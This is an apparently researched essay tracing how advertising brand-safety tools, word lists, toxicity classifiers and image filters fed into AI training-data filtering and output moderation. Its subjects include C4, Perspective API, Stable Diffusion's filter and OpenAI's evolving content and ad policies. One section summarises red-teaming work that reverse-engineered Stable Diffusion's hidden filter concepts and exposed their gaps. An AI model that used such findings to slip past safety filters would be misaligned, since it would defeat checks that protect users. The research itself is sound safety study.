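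In its marketing, DoubleVerify promised "the most accurate classification", and IAS advertised itself as "42% more accurate than the next best provider". But DoubleVerify said on its website that its accreditation for detecting and blocking unsafe content was "property-level", meaning it covered whole sites or apps. A check at that level could easily approve Fandom, where most pages are about games and television, and miss an individual racist page. This plausibly explains some of the placements, though Adalytics did not establish which checks each advertiser had bought.

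### Whether adjacency harms a brand

Advertisers pay for brand-safety tools because they assume people think less of a brand when its advertisement appears beside something unpleasant. *Brand safety* (Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 200 adults in Chicago and Austin. Each person watched eight short videos, each preceded by a seven-second advertisement. Two were neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about the terrorist group Islamic State.

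The type of video made no significant difference to whether people remembered the advertisement, liked the brand or intended to buy the product. On a scale from 1 to 6, brands averaged 4.53 when their advertisement ran before an extremist video and 4.44 before a neutral one. The experiment did find differences between advertisements, so it was sensitive enough to detect some effects. But it tested only advertisements that ran before a video, whereas earlier studies had found that people remember advertisements less well when they are shown during breaks in violent or sexual programmes.

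Ross Johnson, Clay Voorhees and Farnoosh Khodakarami reached the opposite conclusion in an online experiment, which the Advertising Research Foundation summarises in *Is Your Brand Protected?* (2023). When advertisements appeared next to negative content, people valued the brand less, felt less loyal to it and were willing to pay less for it. The same project found that over 80 percent of advertising professionals considered brand safety a major concern and that they would pay a 50 percent premium for safe placements. These last two figures measure how much advertisers fear appearing next to negative content, not how much it harms them.

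Industry surveys are consistent with Johnson's experiment but less reliable. CHEQ, which sells protection against bad ad placements, reported that people were 2.8 times less willing to associate with a brand that advertised near negative content. eMarketer's *Offensive Content on Platforms Turns Off Consumers, Tarnishes Ads* warned that this result was self-reported. It also cited another survey, in which 39 percent said such placements did not affect their opinion of the advertiser.

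*Brands in Unsafe Places* (Grewal, Vana and Stephen, 2025) helps explain the conflicting results. In one of its experiments, a brand's average rating was 4.53 when its advertisement appeared beside safe content and 3.70 beside unsafe content. People who only read about the unsafe placement gave almost the same rating, 3.73. The damage may therefore depend on noticing that the brand and the content appeared together, which Bellman's viewers had little reason to do while watching eight videos in a row. If so, a newspaper story about a bad placement could do more harm than the placement itself.

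The effect looks small outside the laboratory. Grewal and colleagues also collected 6.7 million tweets about 86 brands from the week before and the week after a publicised incident. On a scale from −1 to +1, the tone of the tweets fell by between 0.003 and 0.011, depending on the number of days compared. With millions of tweets, even a change that small is statistically significant.

Their most useful result for news publishers comes from a 327-person experiment that separated unsafe content from content that was merely negative. Brands averaged 3.80 beside unsafe content, 4.47 beside negative but safe content, and 4.49 in a control group. If people react to sober reporting on a pandemic as they did to the negative but safe content, the advertisers that blocked "coronavirus" gave up a large audience and prevented almost no harm to their brands.

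## Word lists, toxicity scores and nudity detectors in AI training and output filters

Like advertisers, developers of early language models and image generators had far more material than anyone could look at. Before they wrote detailed harm policies, many used filters that other people had built for commercial websites. These filters came with names for what they removed, such as "bad words" and "toxicity", but little explanation of who it would harm.

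### A word list from a photo library

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, suggests search words as customers type. Because users supply the keywords for the pictures, staff compiled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep certain words out of the suggestions. They wrote that they chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They called the choice subjective and invited readers to add to the list.

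Google researchers also used Shutterstock's word list to filter training text for language models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019) describes how they started with Common Crawl, a public archive that yields about 20 terabytes of scraped web text a month, most of it menus, error messages and gibberish. To extract clean English, they used rules that were crude but easy to run. One dropped any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets appear in computer code but not in ordinary prose. Another dropped any page that contained a word on Shutterstock's list. They named the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

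C4's filter removed a whole page for a single match, whatever the page's length or subject. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove a long article on sex differences in heart disease. The list was made for search suggestions, where a match has a much milder effect. A customer can still type a word that the search box doesn't suggest, but a model trained on C4 can't learn from a page missing from it.

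*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the word-list rule. The rule removed about 8 percent of the pages, cutting them from 395 million to 365 million, and 21 percent of the text, cutting it from 198 billion tokens (roughly, words) to 156 billion. By these figures, the dropped pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

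Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 dropped pages into 50 groups by subject. Largely sexual groups held only 31 percent of the pages, and others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, pages with words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be dropped. Many of those pages were offensive or sexual, but in a sample the researchers read, 22 percent of the dropped pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither.

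The differences between dialects were larger. The rule removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets and census data, so it may be unreliable on ordinary web pages, and it classifies a page's wording rather than its author. I would be surprised if these limits explained the sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English.

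One cause is that the list includes a spelling of the N-word that black speakers often use among themselves without hostility.

Raffel and colleagues had practical reasons for filtering out offensive language automatically. It seemed unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarising, and nobody could read 20 terabytes of text. Models trained on the cleaned text also did better on every task than models trained on the uncleaned text, even though there was eight times as much uncleaned text. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they scored 71.36, compared with 68.04 for models trained on the uncleaned text. But Raffel and colleagues tested all their cleaning rules together, so the gain may have come entirely from removing menus and duplicates.

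The people who borrowed Shutterstock's word list named it and linked to it, so this borrowing is documented. The list reflects the photo library's judgment about words in its own search box. Advertisers' keyword lists work in much the same way, but nobody has traced Shutterstock's words to advertising or film.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web text. Some later corpora used other methods. One, described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), identified adult pages using a list of about 3.7 million web addresses that schools normally use to control internet access. This list was also borrowed, though its original purpose was to protect children. Shutterstock's word list is no longer maintained, according to *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, a successor with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages.

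### Perspective's definition of toxicity

Other developers turned from word lists to classifiers. The best known was Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to help websites moderate their comments. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1. Like the scores from OpenAI's filter, this reflects how confident the classifier is that the comment is toxic, not how toxic it is.

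*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign that grew out of video-game culture. Jigsaw also cited a survey in which 27 percent of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. The team concluded that abuse silences people and built that idea into its definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make you leave a discussion".

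The definition serves several interests. A woman who is harassed out of public debate suffers a real injury. A newspaper also loses a customer when a reader leaves, and Jigsaw advertised to publishers that Perspective "has been shown to increase engagement". Lucas Dixon, formerly Jigsaw's chief scientist, told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", because people might otherwise move to closed platforms that Google could not search.

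These interests don't always coincide with preventing harm. For example, a polite comment recommending a dangerous fake cure may not drive anyone away, and a justified accusation of racism might end a conversation.

Perspective's training data did not quite match the definition either. At least ten paid workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the workers could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it was likely to make people leave, whereas the public definition requires both. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. That result fits poorly with a definition based on leaving, but it does not refute it, because bystanders may keep reading a hostile exchange that its target wants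 to leave.

### From newspaper comments to language models

Around 2020, researchers began using Perspective to score text generated by language models. In the RealToxicityPrompts test, a language model receives about 100,000 openings from web text and continues each one 25 times. Perspective scores the continuations, and researchers count how many openings lead to at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

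In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at Google's sister company DeepMind adopted Jigsaw's definition and also used the scores to filter training data. They removed every C4 document that scored above a chosen threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22 percent of the documents. The model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic continuation for 44 percent of harmless openings, compared with 17 percent for the model trained on the strictest selection. Adding a second classifier to screen the output reduced the figure to 1 percent.

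Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But after strong filtering, they often disagreed with the high scores Perspective still gave, so a further fall in the score might not reflect much real improvement. The filtered models also became worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups. Welbl and colleagues noted that Perspective was operating outside its intended use, since Jigsaw had built it for forum comments. They defended automatic scores as a "first, low-cost indication" but argued that human judgment must ultimately decide whether a model has improved.

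Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined the harm to minority dialects more closely in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested four methods of reducing toxicity on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and the others used labelled comments to steer or screen its output. The labels came from Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw released for a public competition. The researchers used Perspective only to sort the test tweets into toxic and harmless, so the study provides more evidence about Jigsaw's data and this general approach than about Perspective's scores.

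The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. To test African American English, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in each dialect. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on the African American English versions, and at the strongest setting of another method it was almost 400 times higher. Few developers would use a setting that extreme, but the gap also widened with stronger detoxification under the other methods. Crowd workers who compared the models' continuations also found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the opening was in African American English.

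Xu and colleagues blame the labels. Annotators who don't know a dialect can mistake it for rudeness. Abusive comments also often name the group they attack, so a classifier learns to treat the name as a sign of abuse. One tester suspected that YouTube's classifier had done this with "gay". Jigsaw's researchers found that their tool, Perspective, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. They published the result and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing such terms to the training data. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective had improved considerably by then but still made mistakes in common uses.

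Better labels would not settle every case, because people disagree about what is toxic, and using a single score means favouring some people's standard over others'. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

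### What researchers lost by relying on one score

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Using it for both hides its mistakes. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, filtering removes the dialect from the training data, and a model that never learned it then gets a better score than one that did.

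Jigsaw also retrained the classifier, and users could not keep an older version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of openings that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent, and the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark changed. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old published one could therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model's safety.

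There were good reasons to use Perspective despite its flaws. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, which no team of moderators could have done. It detected hate speech poorly in realistic conditions, but the academic alternatives did worse. Jigsaw advised websites against fully automated moderation, and it published enough about its own failures that critics know more about them than about most competitors' failures.

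Welbl and colleagues adopt Perspective's definition of toxicity and cite it, so this borrowing is documented too. Perspective's documented roots are in comment moderation, not in film or brand safety. For example, The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that the newspaper's moderators had reviewed. Jigsaw used them for a separate set of scores, including one for how likely the newspaper was to reject a comment.

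Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to "less demand for a standalone tool" now that AI has advanced, and Jigsaw is not helping users migrate. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions and so keeps Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation filter uses thirteen categories instead of that single concept, while Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let developers write their own definitions into the instructions. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on a support site for forum software, users who ask about the closure are likewise advised to adapt a general language model to their community.

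### An image filter that ignored violence

When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, the software included a filter for explicit pictures. The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called vectors, so that a picture of a dog ends up close to the word "dog". After generating an image, the software compared its vector with those of 17 forbidden concepts:

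block the image if similarity(image, concept) > threshold for that concept

A match with any one of 17 concepts replaced the image with a black square. Three more concepts did not block images on their own, but an image close to one of them faced stricter thresholds for the 17.

The developers published the vectors without the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three extra concepts described children. The filter was therefore stricter about nudity when a picture seemed to show a child, but it did not check for violence or gore, even in pictures of children.

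Film raters have been stricter about sex than violence, but they do rate violence, and so did GARM's advertising standard. The 17 concepts leave violence out, so whoever wrote them cannot have copied either scheme whole. The omission was not usual among AI developers either, since OpenAI had removed both violent and sexual images from the training data for its own generator. After publishing their paper, Rando and colleagues learned that the concepts appeared in a little-known file from LAION, an organisation that compiles image datasets for AI. The file listed five special concepts, and Stable Diffusion used three of them. The two groups shared a list, but neither explained how the concepts on it were chosen.

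The filter also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 attempts to generate a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Rando and colleagues substituted Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. For some reason, CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) describes a larger test in which the filter blacked out 1.76 percent of all images, including some generated from the phrase "System Clock".

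Stable Diffusion's team acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Speed probably mattered too, since the team added the filter three days before the public release and a filter built on CLIP needs no new labelled pictures. Later work has treated violence separately. *Attention Shift* (2024), for example, uses requests for children with guns, as well as for nudity, to test ways of making Stable Diffusion safer, and Microsoft's current filter for AI services has a separate category for violent images.

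### "Racy" scores for women's bodies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon were meanwhile selling other businesses image classifiers, some of which scored how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture was. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through these tools. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96 percent and a picture of two men in underwear 14 percent. Google's tool rated a pregnant belly very likely to be racy. It gave its highest score to a demonstration of a breast examination published by the US National Cancer Institute, which Amazon's tool labelled "explicit nudity".

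Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, tested Microsoft's tool with photos of himself. When he posed bare-chested in long trousers, it scored him below 22 percent. The score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra, and to 99 percent when the bra was next to him instead. The classifier had evidently learned to associate bras with sex, much as Jigsaw's had learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse.

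The investigation is less convincing about the consequences. Mauro posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and within an hour the picture of the women had eight views and the picture of the men had 655. LinkedIn may have suppressed the women's picture, but one pair of posts can't rule out other causes, and the journalists could not confirm that LinkedIn used the same classifier. Microsoft replied that its initial checks did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. Such a large gap between matched photographs is hard to dismiss, but hundreds of hand-picked pictures can't establish an overall error rate.

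An earlier DW investigation, *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), used Google's classifier to score image search results and found that searches for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" returned more racy pictures than searches for "American women". Since the classifier may misjudge women's bodies, some of that difference could come from the scores rather than the search results.

The raciness scores have the weakest documented link to generative AI of all these tools. Google and Microsoft later began selling filters for AI models, so staff or data could have passed from the earlier products to the newer ones, but The Guardian did not investigate whether this happened. Microsoft's newer filter grades sexual content by severity and has no category for raciness.

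Amazon said in its defence that its tool "simply returns labels" for human moderators to evaluate and does not decide what is appropriate. That is reasonable when a moderator looks at the breast examination and approves it. An AI service that blocks pictures automatically has no such moderator, so the label alone determines whether a picture is blocked.

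## OpenAI: from "G-rated" images to adult content and advertising

OpenAI has rewritten its content rules several times since it began selling access to its language models in 2020, so its documents show how one developer's definitions changed. An early filter for GPT-3, a model that other companies could build into their own products, labeled each text safe, sensitive or unsafe.

*Getting Started with the OpenAI API and Node.js/JavaScript*, a 2021 tutorial on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the label definitions. The "sensitive" label covered politics, religion, race and nationality as subjects, whatever view the writer took. The tutorial's test question, "What religion are you?", was labeled sensitive.

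"Unsafe" text was language that "some would consider" mean, profane or hateful, that most people would consider unsuitable for work, or that might portray a group in a harmful way. Applying most of this definition means predicting how readers will react, much as film raters predict how parents will.

The filter was itself a language model, which read the text and generated a single digit: 0, 1 or 2. According to the code in *Content-Filter JS code*, another forum thread, developers were to accept a 2 (unsafe) only if the logarithm of its probability was at least −0.355:

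e^(−0.355) ≈ 0.70

The "unsafe" label counted only if the filter gave it a probability of at least about 70 percent. Below that, developers used whichever of the other two labels was more probable. One developer asked what to do with a 1, the code for "sensitive", because OpenAI's documentation gave no instruction beyond accepting it as the result. The label had a definition but no fixed consequence. *ProdRev* (2025), a paper on summarising product reviews, describes using the filter to check reviews for "ethical, political, and religious sentiments", but removal was mandatory only for the unsafe label.

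OpenAI warned customers that the filter produced many false positives, and a reply in the forum thread *How does the content filter work?* explained that it was "built to err on the side of caution". *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) cites a positive statement containing the word "lesbian" that the filter marked as unsafe. YouTube's and Jigsaw's classifiers had made similar mistakes.

Advertisers also avoid politics and religion as subjects. GARM had a category for debated social issues, and Google's list of sensitive topics for advertisers included religion. But the filter only resembles these rules. Its internal name in the tutorial's sample output, "toxicity-double-18", hints that it drew on research on toxic language instead, though a name is weak evidence about a model's training.

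OpenAI's later rules for GPT-3 treated politics differently, defining political content as material "attempting to influence the political process" or meant for campaigning. OpenAI explained this when it dropped the waiting list for access. A question about someone's religion would not fit that definition, nor would most questions about an election.

### The "G-rated" rule

In 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 with a policy that used a film rating as a standard. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* quotes the opening rule, which barred users from making, uploading or sharing pictures "that are not G-rated or that could cause harm". The policy then listed eleven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam.

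OpenAI named a film rating as its standard, so this borrowing is documented. But it borrowed only the label, not the rating process. A panel of parents gives a film its G rating after watching it, whereas DALL·E 2's users had to guess how such a panel would judge a picture that did not exist yet. Several of the eleven categories, such as spam, deception and health misinformation, can't have come from film ratings, because they are problems for websites that publish other people's posts.

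The rule also joined two different tests with "or". The first, a G rating, concerns what young children can watch, while the second concerns injury. A painting of a battlefield might fail the first test without hurting anyone, while a convincing picture of a politician accepting a bribe could pass it and still do damage. Mozilla's author asked who was supposed to be harmed and who would decide, neither of which was specified in the list of categories.

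OpenAI adopted only the mildest film rating, so it applied one standard to all users, including adults, as the Production Code had done for film audiences. A cautious company might reasonably choose that for an experimental product, but it would have been a strange permanent rule for a tool that illustrators and historians might use.

OpenAI seems to have caught few violations of the policy. The Decoder reported that after DALL·E 2 had generated three million images, OpenAI's systems had flagged 0.05 percent of them, and human reviewers confirmed 30 percent of those as violations. That is about 450 confirmed violations from 1,500 flags, so about 70 percent of the flags were false positives. The figures don't show how many violations the systems missed.

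### Removing sex and violence from the training pictures

OpenAI also limited what DALL·E 2 could draw by removing pictures from its training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It filtered out only two subjects, sexual content and graphic violence.

OpenAI said its staff wrote a specification for each subject, collected a few hundred examples that matched it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled pictures the classifier had flagged, to teach it which were harmless. To find what the classifier was missing, the team searched for pictures similar to ones it had wrongly passed and had people label those too.

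Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier over the whole collection with a threshold chosen to catch nearly all the bad pictures, even if it also caught many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can add more pictures later but can't easily make a model forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not violate the company's policy.

To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on filtered pictures and one on unfiltered pictures. The filtered version produced less explicit material. But when prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew mostly men and the filtered version drew almost only men. The likely reason is that filtering had made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6 percent less frequent.

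OpenAI suggested two causes. The original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased against women. The second explanation fits what The Guardian later found in commercial "raciness" scores, but OpenAI did not separate the effects of the two causes.

Its remedy was to make some of the surviving pictures count for more during training. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each picture a weight:

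weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier put the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight was 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so the picture counted four times in training. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1 percent of their original values, but the harmless pictures of women that the filter had removed were still missing.

For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes relaxing the broad filters for sex and violence and adding narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. One stated reason was to reduce the bias against generating women. In effect, OpenAI was admitting that "sexual" had been too broad a category for deciding what to remove.

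### Why the 2022 taxonomy says "undesired"

The taxonomy that Markov and colleagues published in 2022 has five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. These categories probably came from OpenAI's existing rules. In an earlier account of its work on misuse, OpenAI had listed the same five as examples of content that broke its policy and that its classifiers could detect. The paper's review of previous work covers research on hateful, toxic and abusive language, but no film or advertising standard.

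Three of the categories have levels, including a level for acceptable content:

| | Most severe | Less severe | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Involves minors | Acts that could be illegal; other erotic content | Medical or educational material |
| Hate | Threats or calls for violence | Derogatory stereotypes; support for hateful statements | Neutral mention of a group; quotation for commentary |
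| Violence | Extremely graphic | Threats or support for violence | Neutral depiction in context |

The classifier produces eight scores, one for each main category and one for each entry in the "most severe" column.

Markov and colleagues call all this content "undesired" and explain that what people do not want varies with the use, the user and the region. By using this word, OpenAI claims only that some customer might not want a text, not that the text injures anyone. The researchers also concede that much of their data came from an American context and that they designed the taxonomy to fit that data.

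OpenAI has since changed its term for the listed content from "undesired" to "harmful", without publishing any evidence that erotic writing harms its readers. Its current guide for developers introduces the same filter as a way to "detect harmful content" and refers to its "harm categories". Some of the definitions predate both terms. The guide defines sexual content as material meant to arouse sexual excitement, which matches the GPT-3 rules' definition of "adult" content word for word.

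### How the classifier learned the categories

Undesired text is rare, which makes examples hard to collect. Only 0.04 percent of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm (about four in 10,000), and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats (about two in 10,000).

OpenAI therefore used a loop called active learning. The current classifier scores a large random sample of real traffic, with personal details masked. The system then picks some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. People label these texts, the team retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats.

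In a test with three such rounds, about 40 percent of the texts chosen this way were undesired, compared with 3.4 percent of texts chosen at random. For hateful threats, the loop found 22 times as many examples. The method works very well for the harms on the list, but it is unlikely to turn up a kind of harm that has no category, because it mainly sends labellers texts that score highly or uncertainly in an existing one.

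Researchers held regular sessions with the labellers to settle borderline cases and rewrite the instructions. They also audited small batches from each category, half of them texts that labellers had marked as undesired and half texts that the classifier considered likely violations. Simply measuring how often labellers and auditors agreed would not have worked, because almost all texts are harmless and agreement would look high even if everyone missed the rare bad ones.

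No suitable public examples of self-harm or extreme violence existed, so Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the first ones. They also generated 69,000 additional examples to correct a bias in an early version of the classifier, which had confidently marked the phrase "black women" as hateful. Many of these examples came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The classifier's score for detecting hate, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. They reported that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score and that "her" could raise its score for sexual content.

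Markov and colleagues trained OpenAI's classifier partly on half of the training set from Jigsaw's toxic comment competition, so the classifier drew directly on some of Jigsaw's judgments. The two companies' systems still learned different concepts. Jigsaw's Perspective was better at finding what Jigsaw's labellers called toxic (0.98 against 0.93), and OpenAI's classifier was better at finding violence as OpenAI defined it (0.74 against 0.52). Each was more accurate on its own maker's definitions, so neither result shows which filter is better at preventing harm.

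### What OpenAI added to the filter

OpenAI offered the classifier free to developers who used its models. Its announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, gave the example of Inworld, a company that used the classifier to filter its virtual characters' lines and keep them "appropriate for their audiences", which is also the aim of a film rating.

The filter started with seven categories, because OpenAI held back harassment for more work. By December 2023 it had eleven, according to *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's rival filter. The additions were harassment, threatening harassment, and two subcategories of self-harm, intent and instructions. OpenAI has since added a category for advice on illicit acts, such as shoplifting, and another for advice on illicit acts that involve violence or weapons.

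Most of these additions have little to do with what upsets an audience. Film raters and advertisers had no reason to create the self-harm intent or illicit categories. The self-harm intent category covers speakers who are in danger because they are hurting themselves or plan to, and the illicit categories cover advice that somebody could act on.

By contrast, the violence category became broader. The 2022 taxonomy treated neutral depictions of violence in context as acceptable, but the current public definition has no such exception. This helps explain why the filter flagged the war-film frame in OpenAI's guide.

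The filter now checks images, but only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. An image submitted without text always scores 0 for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, because the filter does not check images for those categories. A developer who didn't read the guide closely could think the 0 means that the image contains no such material. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a separate tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

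### Erotica, gore and the delayed adult mode

While a filter only scores content, OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules for what its models should write. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and revised it substantially in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised users freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against "real harm".

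The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the spec's three levels of content. Only sexual content involving minors is prohibited outright. Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. Erotica and gore are "sensitive" content, which a model may produce in appropriate contexts. Models may also transform restricted or sensitive material that a user supplies, for example by translating it.

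This is very different from the G-rated rule. It also treats erotica and gore alike, whereas the Production Code and many of the parents in the film association's surveys were stricter about sex than about violence. The meaning of "sensitive" has also changed, since the GPT-3 filter applied it to a question about religion.

In mid-October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, and users expected the change in December. OpenAI's usage policies of October 29 prohibited "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" in their section on protecting people. This prohibition depends on consent, so it would not cover a love scene between willing adults.

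ChatGPT changed more slowly than OpenAI's rules. A user complained in a forum post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* that ChatGPT still replied that it would never allow explicit content. This is one person's report, and a chatbot's account of its own future rules is unreliable. But the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that OpenAI had postponed the "adult mode" several times and left it without a release date. In September 2026, ChatGPT still applied the old restrictions to requests for erotic content.

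If OpenAI's plan to allow adult content had gone ahead, it would have repeated Hollywood's 1968 change from one standard for everybody to different standards by age. Both depended on a way to keep children out. A cinema can ask for identification at the door, while OpenAI has to estimate users' ages from what it knows about their accounts or ask them to prove their age.

### Rules for teenagers

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. It is also not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Film ratings have no equivalent of that rule, because a film can't form a relationship with an individual viewer.

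OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a related setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, risky viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Roleplay is another category that depends on the user taking part.

Elgan argues that by offering a teen version, OpenAI admits that it knows its chatbot is harmful and knows how to make it less so, but chooses not to do this for adults. The argument is persuasive for features that foster dependence, which can hurt lonely adults as well as lonely teenagers. It is much weaker for explicit content, because rating a film R does not mean conceding that it harms adults, and adults may reasonably want things that their children should not have.

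Common Sense Media, an American group that also reviews films for parents, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that it had failed in five key areas. The group found that promised guardrails were not working, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. A film's label can be too lenient, but the film at least stays the same after raters have seen it, whereas a chatbot writes something new for every child.

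### Which conversations are closed to advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August had extended them to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers for adults on the free plan and Go, a cheaper subscription. When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gave health, mental health and politics as examples of topics where ads would not appear.

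The list has grown a great deal. The November 20 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists 19 examples of "brand-unsafe" subjects, which it says include "widely recognized brand-safety categories". OpenAI's borrowing from advertising in general is therefore documented, although it doesn't name GARM. All twelve GARM categories, including online piracy, profanity and contentious social issues, have at least a partial counterpart on the list.

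Comparing this list with the moderation filter shows how much OpenAI kept on the advertising side:

| Subject | GARM | OpenAI's moderation filter | Closed to ads in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Category | No category | If central to the content |
| Contentious social issues | Category | No category | Yes |
| Misinformation | Category | No category | If promoted or invented as fact |
| Weapons | Category | Only in advice on illicit acts | Any discussion about them |
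| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No category | No category | Yes |
| Grief or loneliness | No category | No category | Yes |

The last two rows belong to a second group, "sensitive user contexts", which also includes serious illness, housing instability and urgent legal trouble. OpenAI reasons that an advertisement could feel intrusive at such a moment. This group of rules protects the user more than the brand. It also describes the user's situation, which Egal and Taskin found that AI harm taxonomies seldom do. If a user is recognised as grieving, however, the only effect under these rules is that no advertisement appears.

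OpenAI's ad placement system considers whether a subject is central to a conversation, so a passing mention of a war need not make the conversation ineligible for ads. An educational or fictional purpose does not automatically make a conversation eligible. GARM treated educational content more leniently, rating it low risk, but OpenAI has published no such risk levels for advertisers to choose from. Some advertisers can choose a list of "Negative Phrases" to avoid, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. Newspapers lost advertising during the pandemic because of keyword lists of this kind.

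The policy also refers to film ratings in their original sense. A studio may advertise an R-rated film in ChatGPT if the advertisement and its landing page are not explicit or graphic.

### Whether advertising changes the answers

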